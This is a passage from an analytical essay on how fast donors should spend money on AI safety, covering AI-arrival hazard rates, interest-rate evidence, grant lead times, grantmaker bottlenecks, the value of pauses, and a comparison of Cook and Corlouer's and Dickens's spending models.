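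AI might make shareholders richer while workers, who hold much of their savings in safe assets, expect to become poorer and save more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% but the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero, and the extra return on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. A charitable fund has no wages to lose, so if this model is right, it could hold shares and earn a high return even when interest rates show no sign that AI is coming. Interest rates could also fall because wealthy shareholders save most of their gains and lend them out, or because investors expect growth to improve the government's finances. Andrews and Farboodi can't tell which explanation is correct, though they find little evidence that investors thought the government less likely to default.

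So low interest rates are weak evidence against transformative AI in general. They are stronger evidence that few investors expect 30% growth soon, because most of the alternative models concern slower growth. A donor's chance to make a difference could also end without affecting bonds much. If AI companies automate their own research in 2028 but the wider economy takes another decade to change, safety donors would need to spend their money long before the growth that bond investors care about.

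Given this evidence, betting against bonds looks like a poor strategy. Each fall of 0.1 percentage points in the yield raises the price of a thirty-year zero-coupon bond by about 3%, so a short seller would have tended to lose money when AI was advancing faster than forecasters expected. Nvidia's share price did not react reliably to the releases either, so the stock is an uncertain hedge against short timelines, at least over a few weeks.

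A donor who expects AI shares to return 20% a year is betting that other investors have underestimated AI companies. It would be odd for that donor to infer the hazard from interest rates, because bond investors may have underestimated AI too. The table sets δ at 1%, crowding at 5% and φ at zero.

| Source of the donor's beliefs | Return | Hazard | Break-even return | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
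| Markets for both | 5% | 0.7% | 6.7% | Give now |
| Optimism about AI shares, Metaculus for the hazard | 20% | 18% | 24% | Give now |
| Optimism about AI shares, bond market for the hazard | 20% | 0.7% | 6.7% | Wait |

The combination in the last row is possible. Halperin thinks AI could bring a boom like that of the late 1990s, in which AI companies make a lot of money but growth never comes near 30%. A small donor who expects that future, and who thinks the window for their cause will stay open that whole time, has a good case for keeping the shares. With no crowding, the first donor should wait too, and the second would gain about one percentage point a year by waiting.

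## Do some opportunities close before AI arrives, and can spending keep them open?

A grant can come too late even if the donor makes it years before AI arrives. A new research group may need a year to hire staff and two more to produce results, which help only if the opportunity to use them is still open. Elections and parliamentary votes end other opportunities on dates unrelated to AI.

### Grants that take years to work

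The *lead time*, *L*, is the number of years between a grant and its effect. A grant made in year *t* works only if the window is still open in year *t* + *L*, and the probability of that is *S*(*t* + *L*). At a constant hazard of 12% a year, a three-year project that starts today has a 70% chance of finishing in time, a five-year project 55% and a ten-year project 30%.

If the hazard is constant, a long lead time is no reason to start a project first, and the same is true of benefits spread over many years. If the trustees put off the three-year project by a year, its chance of taking effect in time falls by 11%, from 70% to 62%. If they put off a grant that works at once, its chance also falls by 11%, from 100% to 89%. The lead time does lower the project's value, perhaps so far that the trustees shouldn't fund it at all.

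If the hazard rises over time, delaying a project can expose it to more risk. Suppose the hazard is 5% a year for three years and 25% a year after that. A three-year project that starts now will finish just before the hazard jumps. If it starts a year later, the hazard will be 25% in its final year.

| Hazard | Instant grant: made now, or in a year | Three-year project: started now, or in a year |
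|---|---|---|
| 12% throughout | 100%, or 89% | 70%, or 62% |
| 5% for three years, then 25% | 100%, or 95% | 86%, or 67% |
| 25% for three years, then 5% | 100%, or 78% | 47%, or 45% |

The loss from a year's delay roughly equals the hazard in the year after the project would have finished. In the second row, that hazard is 5% for the instant grant and 25% for the slow one, whose actual loss is 22%. In the third row, the hazard is higher for the instant grant, so that grant is more urgent.

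The Metaculus forecast looks more like the third row, with a hazard that falls from 22% at first to 12% in the early 2030s. A donor who relies on it should give quick grants more urgency than slow ones, though a five-year project would have only a 44% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives. Donors who expect the hazard to rise should start their slow projects first.

The philosopher Toby Ord makes this kind of estimate for books in *Broad Timelines* (2026). He allows five years from planning a book until it has much influence, and gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so a book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. (He means AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038.) Ord used to think it was too late to write another book, but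 now believes he gave that argument too much weight. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

On Ord's numbers, a five-year project has to do 1.25 times as much good as an instant one to be worth choosing. On the Metaculus numbers, it has to do 2.3 times as much. That would rule out many doctorates and new research institutes, but not the exceptional ones.

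Some preparations matter most shortly before transformative AI arrives. Denkenberger, a commenter on Carol N's reply to MacAskill, cites growing crops under simulated nuclear winter and building pilot factories as examples. Both take years, and Denkenberger expects the risks of nuclear war and pandemics to be much higher close to AI's arrival. For a donor who agrees, the deadline for this work is the start of that period.

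### Opportunities with their own closing dates

When an opportunity ends on a known date, the last useful day to start is that date minus the lead time. If a legislature will vote on a bill in two years and a campaign needs eighteen months to build support, donors have six months to fund it, whatever they believe about AI.

Carol N's main example of something to fund in 2026 was the US midterm elections, which took place on 3 November. Donors who missed them must wait for the federal elections of November 2028, whose winners take office in January 2029. Metaculus forecasts a 34% chance that the first general AI system will have arrived by then. If political influence is worthless after that system arrives, waiting for the next election reduces the expected value of the money by about a third, before counting investment returns.

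Other opportunities close on dates that nobody knows. For example, an AI company might at any time settle how it tests models before release, and outsiders would then find its standards hard to change. If this has a 20% chance of happening each year, on top of a 12% hazard of AI's arrival, the two hazards add up to 32%. With a δ of 1%, a small donor who can fund only this work would need a return above 33% a year to justify waiting.

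Donors still have their money after a company settles its standards. If their next-best grant would do 80% as much good, the 20% annual chance of losing the opportunity lowers their expected return from waiting by only 4 percentage points a year, and the break-even return is 17%. Trustees with a broad purpose should therefore fund such an opportunity promptly but spend the rest of the fund more slowly.

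The opportunity to train researchers may close once AI automates research. A doctoral student who starts in 2027 will finish around 2032, and their skills may be worth much less if AI companies have automated most research by then.

Ord's earlier essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), argued that people should start early on work that changes the direction of a field, improves skills and organisations, or attracts more people, and on research that has to go through many stages in sequence. He saw a strong reason to wait before researching a specific danger. People can't yet see what the danger will look like, so they may work on the wrong problem, which he called nearsightedness. He thought that specific research done in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work to attract more people might be worth ten times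 as much.

That advice assumed a long wait. Ord cited a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, and he suggested that an hour of early movement building could produce a hundred hours of work later. A movement that grows by 20% a year takes about 25 years to grow a hundredfold, and it would only double in the four years before the current Metaculus median. Researchers can also see today's AI systems, so they are less likely to prepare for the wrong kind of AI. The shorter wait and the better knowledge of AI systems both favour funding specific research now.

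Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a reason to do some of that research early even when AI seemed far off. If AI arrives early, only people already working on the problem can prepare for it, whereas many more will have time to prepare for a late arrival. If success depends on the logarithm of the total work on a problem (η = 1), an extra year of work does more good when AI arrives early, because less work will have been done by then.

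He used median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to compare safety work for AI arriving within 20 years with safety work for AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. Early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival, but work on it was 1.5 times as well targeted, and the later problem would receive ten times as many resources. Multiplying the three factors gives 3.3, so extra work on the early problem was about three times as valuable.

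In a second model, work done today attracts more work tomorrow, and the value of extra work depends on how much people have already done. The later problem had received three times as much work as the earlier one. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so extra work on the later problem was about one and a half times as valuable as extra work on the earlier one. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the models. The estimates were also rough, with individual answers for the ratio of future resources ranging from 1.4 to 30.

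This mainly affects what trustees fund with each year's budget. They can't postpone a grant that will help only if AI arrives soon, whereas other donors will probably have time to fund work for a late arrival. The case for leaving work to later donors is weaker for grants that build up a field, because these may attract that later money and work.

### When donors can't spend fast enough

The spending formula assumes that trustees can carry out whatever rate it gives. Suppose instead that they can place only $100 million a year well, that every dollar up to this limit does equal good, and that anything beyond it is wasted. Ignoring returns, they need ten years to give away the $1 billion. With a 12% hazard, the amount they can expect to place before arrival is

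$100 million × (1 − e^(−0.12 × 10)) / 0.12 = $582 million

or about 58% of the fund. With a 5% return, the money lasts almost fourteen years and the expected total rises to about $675 million.

| Limit per year | Years needed | Expected grants before arrival |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20 | $379 million |
| $100 million | 10 | $582 million |
| $200 million | 5 | $752 million |
| $500 million | 2 | $889 million |

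With η = 1 and δ = 1%, the trustees would start by spending 13% under the formula, or $130 million. They can't spend that much, so working out whether the right figure is 13% or 20% wouldn't help them, but doubling the limit would add $170 million in expected grants.

People disagree about how high the real limit is. According to Carol N, MacAskill estimates that the good opportunities available today could absorb perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In reply, she half-jokingly lists some ways to spend a few hundred million at once, including buying Hampshire College.

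Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), thinks AI safety is held back by a shortage of people who can find and check grants. He wrote in May that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million (lukeprog 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*). Without that hire, the money usually sits in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion to AI grants in 2026 from its main funder alone.

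Suppose one extra grantmaker raises the trustees' limit from $100 million to $130 million a year. The expected total then rises by $71 million, from $582 million to $653 million, which would cover a very large salary for the grantmaker.

Several readers doubted that grantmakers are so scarce. The writer Scott Alexander named five organisations that he thought could use an extra $10 million. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary grantmakers who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. He argued that if this is easy, Coefficient Giving could do the same, and if it is hard, the Survival and Flourishing Fund is doing harm. Muehlhauser replied that an organisation with a funding gap may be trying to diversify its donors, may fall below his team's standard, or may be waiting in the queue. He also expected his new staff to spend most of their time identifying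 missing projects and recruiting founders for them, which takes far longer per dollar than answering applications.

Marcus Abramovitch tried to check the claim with a rough estimate of 1,400 people working on AI safety and 50 grantmakers. That is 28 workers per grantmaker, and he thought a grantmaker should be able to handle more. A Coefficient Giving employee replied that the first figure was probably too low and that people who could work in the field if funded matter more. That reply is fair if the new staff bring in new people, but it makes the claim hard to test because nobody can count projects that don't exist yet.

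Another commenter, Buhl, asked why the organisation didn't lower its standard of evidence instead. Julian Hazell, a colleague of Muehlhauser's, replied that grantmakers in the field seemed to be investigating less rigorously than a year earlier. Lowering standards can make sense when there is a deadline. Suppose the trustees can place $100 million a year in excellent grants and any amount in grants half as good. With a 12% annual hazard and no investment return, a dollar held for 5.8 years has only an even chance of being used, so saving it for an excellent grant does no more good on average than making a lesser grant today. The trustees should keep about $580 million for excellent grants over the next 5.8 years and give away the other $420 million now.

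If grants half as good are available without limit, hiring matters less than Muehlhauser thinks. His position is stronger if hasty grants are useless or harmful.

Raising the limit also takes time. If the trustees double it today, they can expect to place $752 million. That figure falls to $711 million if the change takes a year and to $651 million if it takes three. Carol N argues that new organisations need years to work out what to do and to earn trust, and that donors need practice too. She quotes MacAskill, who agrees in part, as saying that the best spending now is often whatever will let a donor give more, faster and more effectively at the crucial time. *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* warns that grantmakers may have as little as nine months to start much of this work from nothing. So even a donor who plans to spend most of a fortune late has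 a reason to pay for staff and new organisations early.

### Spending that changes the hazard

In the calculations so far, grants have no effect on when AI arrives. The model in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* also treats arrival dates as fixed. But some donors give to reduce the yearly risk of extinction or to delay AI's arrival.

*Optimal Allocation of Spending on Existential Risk Reduction* (Alaya 2021) models a philanthropist who lives forever and wants humanity to last as long as possible. The philanthropist can invest the fund at a safe interest rate or spend some of it to lower the current risk of extinction. If the fund starts small, the best plan is to spend nothing until it reaches a certain size, then increase spending by a roughly constant amount each year.

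In this model, money protects people only while the philanthropist is spending it. A small fund can therefore buy more protection later by growing first, as long as the interest rate is higher than the risk of extinction. Alaya calls the model too simplistic and suspects that this assumption makes it favour waiting too much. Suppose instead that spending makes a lasting improvement, and that the risk will be high for only the next twenty years. An improvement made now protects people for all twenty years, while one made next year protects them for nineteen, so waiting a year loses about 5% of the protection, in addition to the risk of extinction in the meantime. With ten years left, waiting a year loses about 10%.

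If the hazard of AI arrival has no end date, a policy with lasting effects is no more urgent than one with temporary effects. For example, a policy that lowers the annual hazard from 12% to 11% adds about four weeks to the average wait for AI if it works for one year, and about nine months if it works permanently. But postponing either version by a year reduces its expected effect by the same 11%, as with lead times under a constant hazard.

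A donor who buys a delay can spend the rest of the fund more slowly. If the hazard falls from 12% to 10%, the best spending rate at η = 1 falls from 13% to 11%. Trustees who can place only $100 million a year would expect to place $632 million instead of $582 million. The extra grantmaker would increase their own grants by more, but a delay would also give every other safety funder more time.

Some proposals would give funders much more time. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. If an agreement guaranteed this delay, safety funders would have at least thirteen years, and at η = 1 and a δ of 1% they should spend no more than about 8% a year. Until then, they should plan for the hazard they face without one.

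### Whether a delay makes arrival safer

Delaying AI helps only if it removes more risk than it adds. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) separates *state risks*, such as asteroid strikes, which accumulate while people remain vulnerable to them, from *step risks*, which come with a single event such as the creation of superintelligence. More time for alignment research can reduce the step risk from AI, but state risks keep accumulating in the meantime, and people might invent another dangerous technology.

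In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give a reason for caution about slowing technology in general. Once a dangerous technology exists, halting progress leaves the danger in place, while faster growth can bring protective technology sooner and make societies richer and so willing to pay more for safety. They find that total risk is typically lowest when technology grows at a positive rate, which may well be high. An earlier version of the paper (2024) allows for exceptions, such as extreme policy failures or cases in which acceleration itself adds to the danger. That version considers speeding up all technologies equally, so donors could accept its result and still want to slow only the most dangerous AI research.

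Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the same distinction to AI alone. One danger comes from having a system of a given capability in use, and it accumulates every month. The other comes from each advance to a stronger system and depends on how far capability rises, however long that takes. Slowing down gives the first danger more months to accumulate and leaves the second unchanged. Safety research reduces both. If a company pauses and then develops AI just as it would have done anyway, an extra month is worth

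(protection learned in a month × danger still ahead) − danger during the month

Gan illustrates this with the period between the AI Futures Project's automated coder and TED-AI (AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks). In the Project's worked example, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of a catastrophic loss of control is 75%. The monthly hazards therefore sum to 1.386, since 1 − e^(−1.386) is 75%. A month of research lowers all later hazards by 8.3%, while the system available at the start adds a hazard of only 0.002 a month. A month's pause at the start therefore reduces the sum by about 0.117, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 72%. A twelve-month pause lowers it to 40%.

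Gan chose the productivity of research to match an outcome that the AI Futures Project had assumed, so the 40% is not an independent finding. The 75% is also high compared with the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites, which have medians of 5% to 10%. If both kinds of danger are smaller by the same proportion, a pause prevents less harm, but the best date for it stays the same.

The timing results are more useful to donors. In Gan's scenario, a pause helps less the later it begins, and from about month 16 it does more harm than good, because the system in use is already dangerous and little further danger lies ahead. A later pause can be better if safety researchers learn more from stronger systems and their early results go out of date. If research productivity triples over the period and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best start for a twelve-month pause moves to month 9. Even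 then, starting in month 9 lowers the chance of catastrophe by only three percentage points more than pausing at once.

If safety research achieves nothing, stretching the same development over a longer time makes catastrophe more likely, by about five percentage points in one of Gan's examples. An early pause can still help a little if computing power keeps growing, because the company then passes through the most dangerous levels faster. A donor who pays for a delay should therefore also make sure that someone is funding safety research during the delay. If the danger ahead stays the same, doubling the protection gained from research each month roughly doubles the value of a month's delay.

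Research can reduce the danger of an advance only if it is done before that advance. The danger per month gives donors a reason to seek a pause while the systems in use are still weak. Political work for a pause also takes time. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes domestic regulation that would control when companies develop AI above a given capability level. If donors start a two-year campaign for such a law when the automated coder arrives, it will succeed six months after Gan's 18-month period has ended.

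## Why do published models recommend anything from 3% to 35% a year?

Two published models calculate a spending rate for AI safety as a whole. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (2021), Michael Dickens found that donors should spend about 3% of their money a year around the time transformative AI is expected to arrive, and never more than 5%. In October 2022, Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, found rates from about 5% to 35% a year.

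Part of the gap comes from different forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, but much of it remains when the forecasts are similar. With a median arrival date about 30 years away, Dickens's recommended rate peaks at 3%, while Cook and Corlouer's is 5% to 15%. With a median about a decade away, Dickens's rate peaks at 5% and Cook and Corlouer's is 25% to 35%. The most likely main reason is that Dickens assumes donors can still use their money after AI arrives, while Cook and Corlouer assume they cannot.

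### From money to a chance of success

Cook and Corlouer model a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk and wants the highest chance that AGI goes well. Users of the model decide what "well" means, for example that AGI causes no existential catastrophe or that it shares human values. Users also supply the forecast and the definition of AGI it uses.

The funder holds three stocks: money (*M*), safety research (*R*) and influence over the people developing AI (*I*). Research includes skilled researchers as well as knowledge, and influence ranges from personal contacts to laws. Each year the funder spends x_R on research and x_I on influence, and saves the rest. With the main inputs filled in and money in millions of dollars, the stocks change at these yearly rates:

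M′ = r(t)M − x_R − x_I

R′ = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R

I′ = b(t) x_I^0.2 I^0.3 − 0.25I

The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 represent diminishing returns. Ten times as much spending on research in a year produces only twice as much new research, and ten times as much spending on influence produces 1.6 times as much new influence. In the terms used so far, η is 0.7 for research and 0.8 for influence.

The last term in each of the lower two equations is decay. Research loses 3% a year as AI methods change, and influence loses 25%, for instance because a company that listens to the funder falls behind its rivals. Of the stocks bought in 2022, 79% of the research would remain in 2030 but only 14% of the influence. (The published influence equation has the opposite sign on its last term, apparently by mistake, since the accompanying text describes a loss.)

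People who already have influence also find it easier to get more, which the factor I^0.3 represents. But the influence that a given amount of spending buys, b(t), falls as more people compete for the attention of AI developers. Cook and Corlouer guess that by 2022 b(t) had fallen to 60% of its 2015 level and that it will eventually reach 2%. So the funder has a reason to buy influence early, while it is cheap, and a reason to buy it late, so that it hasn't worn off when AGI arrives.

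Research and influence combine into preparedness, *P*:

P = [γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here γ sets the relative importance of research, and ρ sets how well research and influence can replace each other. At ρ = 1, enough research can fully make up for a lack of influence. When ρ is very negative, whichever is scarcer limits preparedness. Cook and Corlouer use 0.3 because they think the problem is mainly technical but nobody can solve it in practice without influencing developers.

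If AGI arrives when preparedness is *P*, the chance of success is

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(P − P₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve that starts almost flat, is steepest where the chance of success is 50%, and flattens again near 100%. P₀ is the preparedness that gives a 50% chance, and *l* sets how steep the curve is. The three levels of difficulty in the results are three versions of this curve. The last column, which is calculated from the other two, shows how much preparedness the funder must add to reach a 50% chance.

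| Difficulty | Chance of success if AGI arrived in 2022 | Steepness, *l* | Extra preparedness for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.20 | 5.5 units |
| Medium | 10% | 0.10 | 22 units |
| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 64 units |

Finally, the funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive. If f(t) is the probability density of arrival in year *t*, the funder maximises

U = ∫ Q(t) f(t) e^(−δt) dt

which is the chance of success averaged over the possible arrival dates, with later dates marked down by δ.

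No formula gives the best plan, so Cook and Corlouer search for it numerically, using a method called optimal control. The method gives each stock a value, *v*, which is how much one more unit of that stock would add to *U*. On the best plan, the last dollar spent on research is worth exactly as much as a dollar saved:

v_R × 0.3 x_R^(−0.7) = v_M

A similar condition holds for influence. Starting from the three stocks in 2022, the computer searches for a path that satisfies these conditions every year and uses up the money by 2100. The plan it finds may be better only than similar plans, and Cook and Corlouer don't claim that every schedule they publish is the best possible.

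### The inputs of 2022

The model has about 40 adjustable inputs. Cook chose the values and says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each one, "sometimes no more". The main ones not yet mentioned are a fund of $4 billion, growth that falls from 20% a year to 8.5% over about a decade, and a δ of 2%. He thought the fund could plausibly be between $1 billion and $15 billion, and δ between 0.5% and 5%.

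The fund and its growth rate now look badly out of date. Cook and Corlouer estimated that donors connected with effective altruism held $32.3 billion, of which roughly 15% was meant for AI risk. Of the total, $17 billion was the fortune of FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, who lost it a month after they published. Without his fortune, the total is $15.3 billion, and its growth since 2015 drops from about 21% a year to about 7%.

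They used three forecasts of when AGI will arrive, with medians of 2030, 2040 and 2050. Each is a log-normal curve drawn through two points. The 2030 forecast, for example, has a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2030. A log-normal curve has a long tail of late dates.

### The recommended rates

The table gives the average share of the fund to spend each year from 2022 to 2030, split about evenly between research and influence. Cook and Corlouer describe some cells slightly differently in different places, so those cells show ranges.

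| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6% to 8% | 5% to 9% |

A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is likely by 2030, but slower spending if AGI is likely to take until 2040 or later. A plausible explanation is that a funder with decades left can let the money grow before making a serious attempt at a hard problem, while a funder with eight years has to try now.

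These rates are for a fund that grows very fast. If its growth rate falls smoothly from 20% a year towards 8.5%, it averages about 14% up to 2030, so a funder who spends 12% a year still ends the decade richer. Trustees whose investments earn 5% a year would shrink their fund by spending 12%.

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders at the time were spending at most 3% of their AI money a year. The next table shows how much the best plan improves on spending a constant 4% a year, half on research and half on influence.

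| Median arrival | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 37.6% | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| 2040 | 18.4% | 14.9% | 5.85% |
| 2050 | 11.8% | 12.0% | 1.55% |

These are relative gains. If spending 4% a year gave a 20% chance of success, a gain of 39.3% would raise it to about 28%. (The accompanying text gives a gain of around 30% for medium difficulty and a 2040 median, twice the figure in the table.) In the hard case with a 2050 median, choosing the best rate hardly matters. Compared with spending exactly what the fund earns, which also means starting at 20% a year, the gain is usually only 5% to 15%.

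### The simpler model inside this one

The spending rule *s* came from adding up the good done by each year's grants, weighted by the chance that the window was still open. Cook and Corlouer instead add up the chance of success on each possible arrival date. The two sums are the same if the chance of success rises in a straight line with research and research doesn't decay.

To see this, leave out δ for a moment. The arrival density is the rate at which the survival curve falls, so f(t) = −S′(t). Integrating by parts gives

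∫ Q(t) f(t) dt = Q(0) + ∫ S(t) Q′(t) dt

Q(0) is the chance of success with the research that already exists. The integral adds every later improvement, weighted by the probability that AGI arrives after it. If Q = a + kR, an improvement is just *k* times the new research, and the total becomes

Q(0) + k ∫ S(t) x_R^0.3 dt

Apart from constants, this is the sum from which the spending rule came, with η = 0.7. Putting δ back multiplies the weight by e^(−δt), exactly if the hazard is constant and roughly if it is not. (The small difference arises because Cook and Corlouer discount to the date of arrival instead of the date of the grant.)

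So the linear version can show how much of the recommended spending comes from the arrival dates alone. The middle column below keeps their dates, δ, growth and research exponent, but makes success linear and leaves out influence and decay. These rough calculations assume that growth falls smoothly and the plan ends in 2100.

| Median arrival | Average rate to 2030, linear version | Cook and Corlouer, easy to hard |
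|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 16% | 25% to 35% |
| 2040 | 6% | 6% to 18% |
| 2050 | 4% | 5% to 15% |

Moving the median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2030 quadruples the recommended spending rate in the linear version of the model. The rest of the recommended spending must come from the S-shaped curve and from the rising price of influence, which is a reason to buy it early. It's impossible to tell from the published results how much each contributes.

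### What the S-shaped curve adds

In the linear version, each extra unit of preparedness does the same amount of good. On the S-shaped curve for medium difficulty, five extra units raise the chance of success from 10% to 15%, from 50% to 62%, or from 90% to 94%, depending on how prepared people already are. A unit added today is worth the average slope of the curve over all the later dates on which AGI might arrive.

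A funder who can soon afford to spend enough to get through the steep middle of the curve should therefore do so, and has little reason to save money for the flat top. A funder who can't get that far yet may do better to save. The best rate therefore depends on the size of the fund, unlike under the simple rule. Cook and Corlouer find that a funder with ten times as much money should spend at a much higher rate than one with a tenth as much.

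| Starting money | Discounted chance of success |
|---|---|
| $400 million | 9% |
| $2 billion | 22% |
| $4 billion | 32% |
| $6 billion | 39% |
| $40 billion | 67% |

Halving the fund, as Bankman-Fried's losses roughly did, reduces the funder's chance of success by almost a third and should also lower the recommended rate.

The models differ more clearly in how they respond to investment growth. When η is below 1, as it is here, the simple rule gives a higher spending rate if growth is lower. But when Cook and Corlouer cut growth to 5% a year, the best spending rate falls, though it stays above 5%. This is probably because slow growth makes the funder poorer over the whole period, and poorer funders wait longer to spend.

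Several of Cook and Corlouer's other tests gave less surprising results. Spending now should be faster if δ is higher or if returns diminish more slowly. If research can't replace influence, the funder should spend fast to build influence, because they start with too little of it. If research is a perfect substitute, nearly all the money should go to research. Cook and Corlouer were puzzled by one test, in which spending rises if research becomes cheaper as it accumulates, since early work then helps later work, but also rises if research becomes more expensive.

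### Betting on early or late arrival

Some people who expect AGI soon plan for a late arrival because they think they can do nothing about an early one. Cook and Corlouer find that this only occasionally makes sense. For it to do so, the chance of success must be very low today but rise steeply once the funder reaches a level of preparedness that is a few decades away. In addition, δ must be low, and influence must either stay affordable or matter little.

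In their example, the median date for AGI's arrival is 2030, δ is 0.5%, and the chance of success would be 0.1% if AGI arrived immediately. Almost nothing the funder can buy by 2030 would help, so the funder saves for futures in which AGI takes longer.

The opposite bet is to spend fast now even though AGI is probably far away. This makes sense when research is a poor substitute for influence and influence either decays quickly or is about to become expensive. In the example of this bet, the median arrival date is 2050 and the difficulty is medium. If AGI does take until 2050, the funder will have too little influence whatever they do, because it will cost too much by then, so an early arrival is their best chance to make a difference. Cook and Corlouer want more research on this bet because, unlike the bet on late arrival, funders can make it only now.

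### When the inputs are uncertain too

The rates of up to 35% assume that the funder knows every input except the arrival date. In November 2022 Cook instead drew nearly all the inputs at random from ranges he thought plausible. The constant rate that did best on average was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% afterwards.

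These rates are far below most of those for known inputs. Averaging over two possible hazards lowers the best rate in the simple model, and averaging may have a similar effect here, since the draws include many worlds with late arrival or slow growth. A fixed rate is also crude, because it can't rise as arrival gets closer. Cook used few samples and warned that more would give more reliable results. He also assumed the funder could spend some of the leftover money after a final warning, and thought the rates would be higher without that assumption.

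For a donor who isn't sure of the inputs, which is every donor, 8% is probably a better summary of the model than 35%.

### A model in ten-year steps

Dickens asked a narrower question, whether shorter timelines are a reason to spend faster. Like Cook and Corlouer, he treats all AI safety donors as a single donor. In his model, this donor decides once a decade, for two centuries, how much money to spend on research, and invests the rest. If the donor has paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, the AGI is friendly, and otherwise everyone dies.

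Nobody knows how much research is enough, so both the required amount and the arrival date follow log-normal curves. If the donors have spent a total of *Z* on research and have *M* left when AGI arrives, the expected value is

(chance that Z is enough) × log M

so they want to survive and to have money left afterwards. The best plan is the one with the highest average value over all arrival dates.

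| Median arrival | Best spending |
|---|---|
| 10 years away | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1% to 2% |
| About 30 years away | 3% a year at the peak |
| 100 years away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

In general, donors should invest everything while AGI is very unlikely to arrive in the current decade. Once the median arrival date is within a few decades, they should spend about 30% of their money per decade, then slow down again if that date passes without AGI arriving.

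Dickens converts 30% a decade to 3% a year by dividing by ten. Ignoring investment returns, a fund that spends a constant share each year must spend 3.5% a year to use 30% in a decade. If his 5% a year stands for half the fund per decade, the equivalent rate is 6.7%. His figures are therefore slightly closer to Cook and Corlouer's than they appear.

He has little faith in the exact numbers and writes that the model is not correct. Because people are bad at judging exponential growth, he wanted to check mathematically the intuition that short timelines call for faster spending, and the model supported it.

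### Money left after arrival

| Assumption | Dickens | Cook and Corlouer |
|---|---|---|
| Value of money after arrival | Logarithm of the amount, if people survive | None |
| Ten times the spending in one period | Ten times the research | Twice the research |
| Past research | Lasts | Fades by 3% a year |
| Influence over AI developers | Left out | Fades quickly and becomes more expensive |
| Spending decisions | Every ten years | Continuous, to 2100 |

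The top row probably explains most of the gap. In an earlier draft, Dickens gave no value to leftover money and only minimised the chance of extinction. Under that goal, donors spent a much larger share of their money each decade. With short timelines and low investment returns, they spent everything they had left in a single decade, usually the one with the highest risk or the one just before it.

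Suppose donors with $1 billion could give up half of it to improve the odds of survival. In Cook and Corlouer's model, any improvement is worth the money. If the value of leftover money is logarithmic instead, the improvement has to be large enough to make up for the smaller fund. With the fund measured in millions of dollars, its natural logarithm falls from 6.9 to 6.2, so donors who start with a 50% chance of survival need to raise it to at least 55.6%.

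But if they measure the same fund in dollars, log M falls only from 20.7 to 20.0, and a chance of 51.7% is enough. The best spending rate in the model therefore depends partly on the unit of money, because extinction always counts as zero while the value of survival changes with the unit. This is an inference from Dickens's description of the model, and it is a reason not to rely on the 5% ceiling.

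William Kiely, a commenter, objected to valuing the leftover money at all. He argued that if friendly AI can deal with all later risks, the future will be astronomically valuable, and how much money donors have left when it arrives will make almost no difference. Altruists should then just maximise the chance of a good outcome. Dickens replied that he had no firm view about the world after AGI. He kept the leftover money in the model because the answer would be too easy if donors could buy only safety research. He thought it was a stronger result to find that shorter timelines still mean faster spending when money has other uses.

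Kiely wasn't convinced and suggested splitting the money into a fund for AI safety and a fund for everything else, each with its own spending rate. He also found it odd that the donors care about only one cause before AGI and about any cause afterwards. Separate funds seem right for trustees who have already committed a fixed sum to AI safety. For trustees who could still move money to another cause, Dickens's version addresses the better question, though its figure for what the money would be worth is arbitrary.

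Cook later said he thinks the single most likely result of AGI is that people die out or lose control, and that most of the good outcomes look too strange for today's holdings to matter much. He therefore favours more aggressive giving, which fits the assumption in his model.

The other differences are harder to weigh, and nobody seems to have run either model with the other's assumptions. Diminishing returns within a year, which only Cook and Corlouer's model includes, can't explain why its rates are higher, because diminishing returns favour spreading spending out. Their model also includes a rising price of influence, which does favour early spending and has no equivalent in Dickens's model. Both models have an S-shaped chance of success, because in Dickens's the probability that research exceeds an unknown requirement also starts low, climbs and levels off.

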